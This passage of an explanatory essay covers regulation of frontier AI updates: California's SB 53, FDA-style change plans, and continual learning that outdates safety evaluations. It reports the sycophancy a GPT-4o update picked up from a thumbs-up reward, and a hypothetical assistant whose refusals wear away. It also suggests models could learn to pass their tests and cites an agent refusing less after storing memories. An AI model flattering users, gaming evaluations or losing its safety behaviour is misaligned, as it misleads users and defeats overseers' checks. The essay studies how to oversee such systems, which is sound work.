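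California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides. Outsiders can compare the company's decisions with its own rule, but they can't stop a release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, so companies will probably have similar discretion there.

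### Would a change plan work for a chatbot?

The feeding-tube software has one task, and the manufacturer can measure how well the software does it. People use a chatbot for thousands of tasks, and the developer may not know which measurement matters until something goes wrong. OpenAI couldn't have set a useful limit on sycophancy in a plan for GPT-4o if it hadn't thought to test for sycophancy.

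The developer also has to foresee the changes. A medical manufacturer can plan a year ahead to retrain on more X-rays, but a frontier laboratory often discovers a promising training method and wants to use it within weeks. A plan that named only the methods the laboratory already knew would exclude many of its most important updates. Broader wording, such as "improvements to post-training", would cover almost anything and give a reviewer nothing to test.

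A developer could use a plan for routine updates. For example, the plan might allow fine-tuning on new customer-service conversations if the data came from approved sources, the rewards stayed the same, and tests of refusals and flattery showed no more than a stated loss compared with a fixed older version. Any new reward signal or teacher model would need a full review, so the thumbs-up reward in the GPT-4o update would have triggered one before anyone had measured flattery. The reviewers might still have missed the problem, but they would have had a specific change to investigate.

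The FDA's rule about new uses would be less helpful for chatbots. The maker of the intensive-care monitor needs a new submission because it wants to claim that the device can predict a crisis. Chatbot makers rarely make such specific claims, so a model could gain a dangerous ability without any change in its stated purpose. A plan for a chatbot would need to require a review when the model gains an unexpected ability, whether or not the company advertises it.

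### Systems that keep learning

All of these rules assume that a reviewer can examine a particular version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this could stop being true. Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it, so the evaluation describes the model people use. If a model kept adjusting its weights as it served users, the evaluation would describe an earlier version than the one in use.

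The essay describes a hypothetical programming assistant that learns from its users' reactions. When it refuses a request, some users explain that they are security professionals and need the information for their work. Many are telling the truth, and they are more satisfied when the assistant helps. The assistant learns to give in whenever someone objects, although nobody has attacked it or decided to relax its rules. This kind of learning could gradually overwrite its safety training.

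More frequent testing might not solve this, since the model could also learn from the tests and become better at passing them. It would also be unclear when the system legally became a new version. A regulator could require a review after every million conversations, but the number would be arbitrary.

The essay proposes detailed logs of what the model has learned, separate components for safety and learning, and continuous monitoring by regulators. It also suggests requiring a new evaluation if the model drifts too far from the version that passed. But it is hard to choose what to measure. In the earlier two-weight example, a model is safe if the product of its weights is at most 1, and it starts at (0.5, 1). Moving to (0.9, 1.2) is a distance of about 0.45 and makes the model unsafe, with a product of 1.08. Moving to (0.1, 0.6) is a distance of about 0.57, but the model stays safe. A limit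 of 0.5 would therefore miss the unsafe change and require a new evaluation only for the safe one. A limit based on behaviour would avoid this problem but would catch only changes in behaviour that someone had tested.

The essay also suggests monitoring the parts of the model that produce refusals after every batch of updates. This could be faster than asking the model thousands of questions, and it might reveal damage before the model's answers change, but the tools to do it reliably don't exist yet.

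A model can learn from its users and still be released in distinct versions, as Cursor's Composer is. An outside evaluator would struggle to keep up with a new version every five hours, because about 14 more would come out during a three-day evaluation. The evaluator could instead review the update process and Cursor's tests, then check occasional versions for problems the tests missed. The FDA's plans work in a similar way, and the agency is willing to consider plans in which software applies updates automatically. It suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what such updates can change.

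The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concedes that continual learning at scale hasn't reached frontier models and may be some way off. It also distinguishes learning in the weights from stored memories, which a developer can delete. But an agent's behaviour can change a great deal even when its weights are frozen. Shao and colleagues' programming agent refused far fewer harmful requests after it stored summaries of its own work. In Kicker's tests, deleting a memory didn't always work. A legal definition of "version" that covered only the weights would already be too narrow for agents like these.
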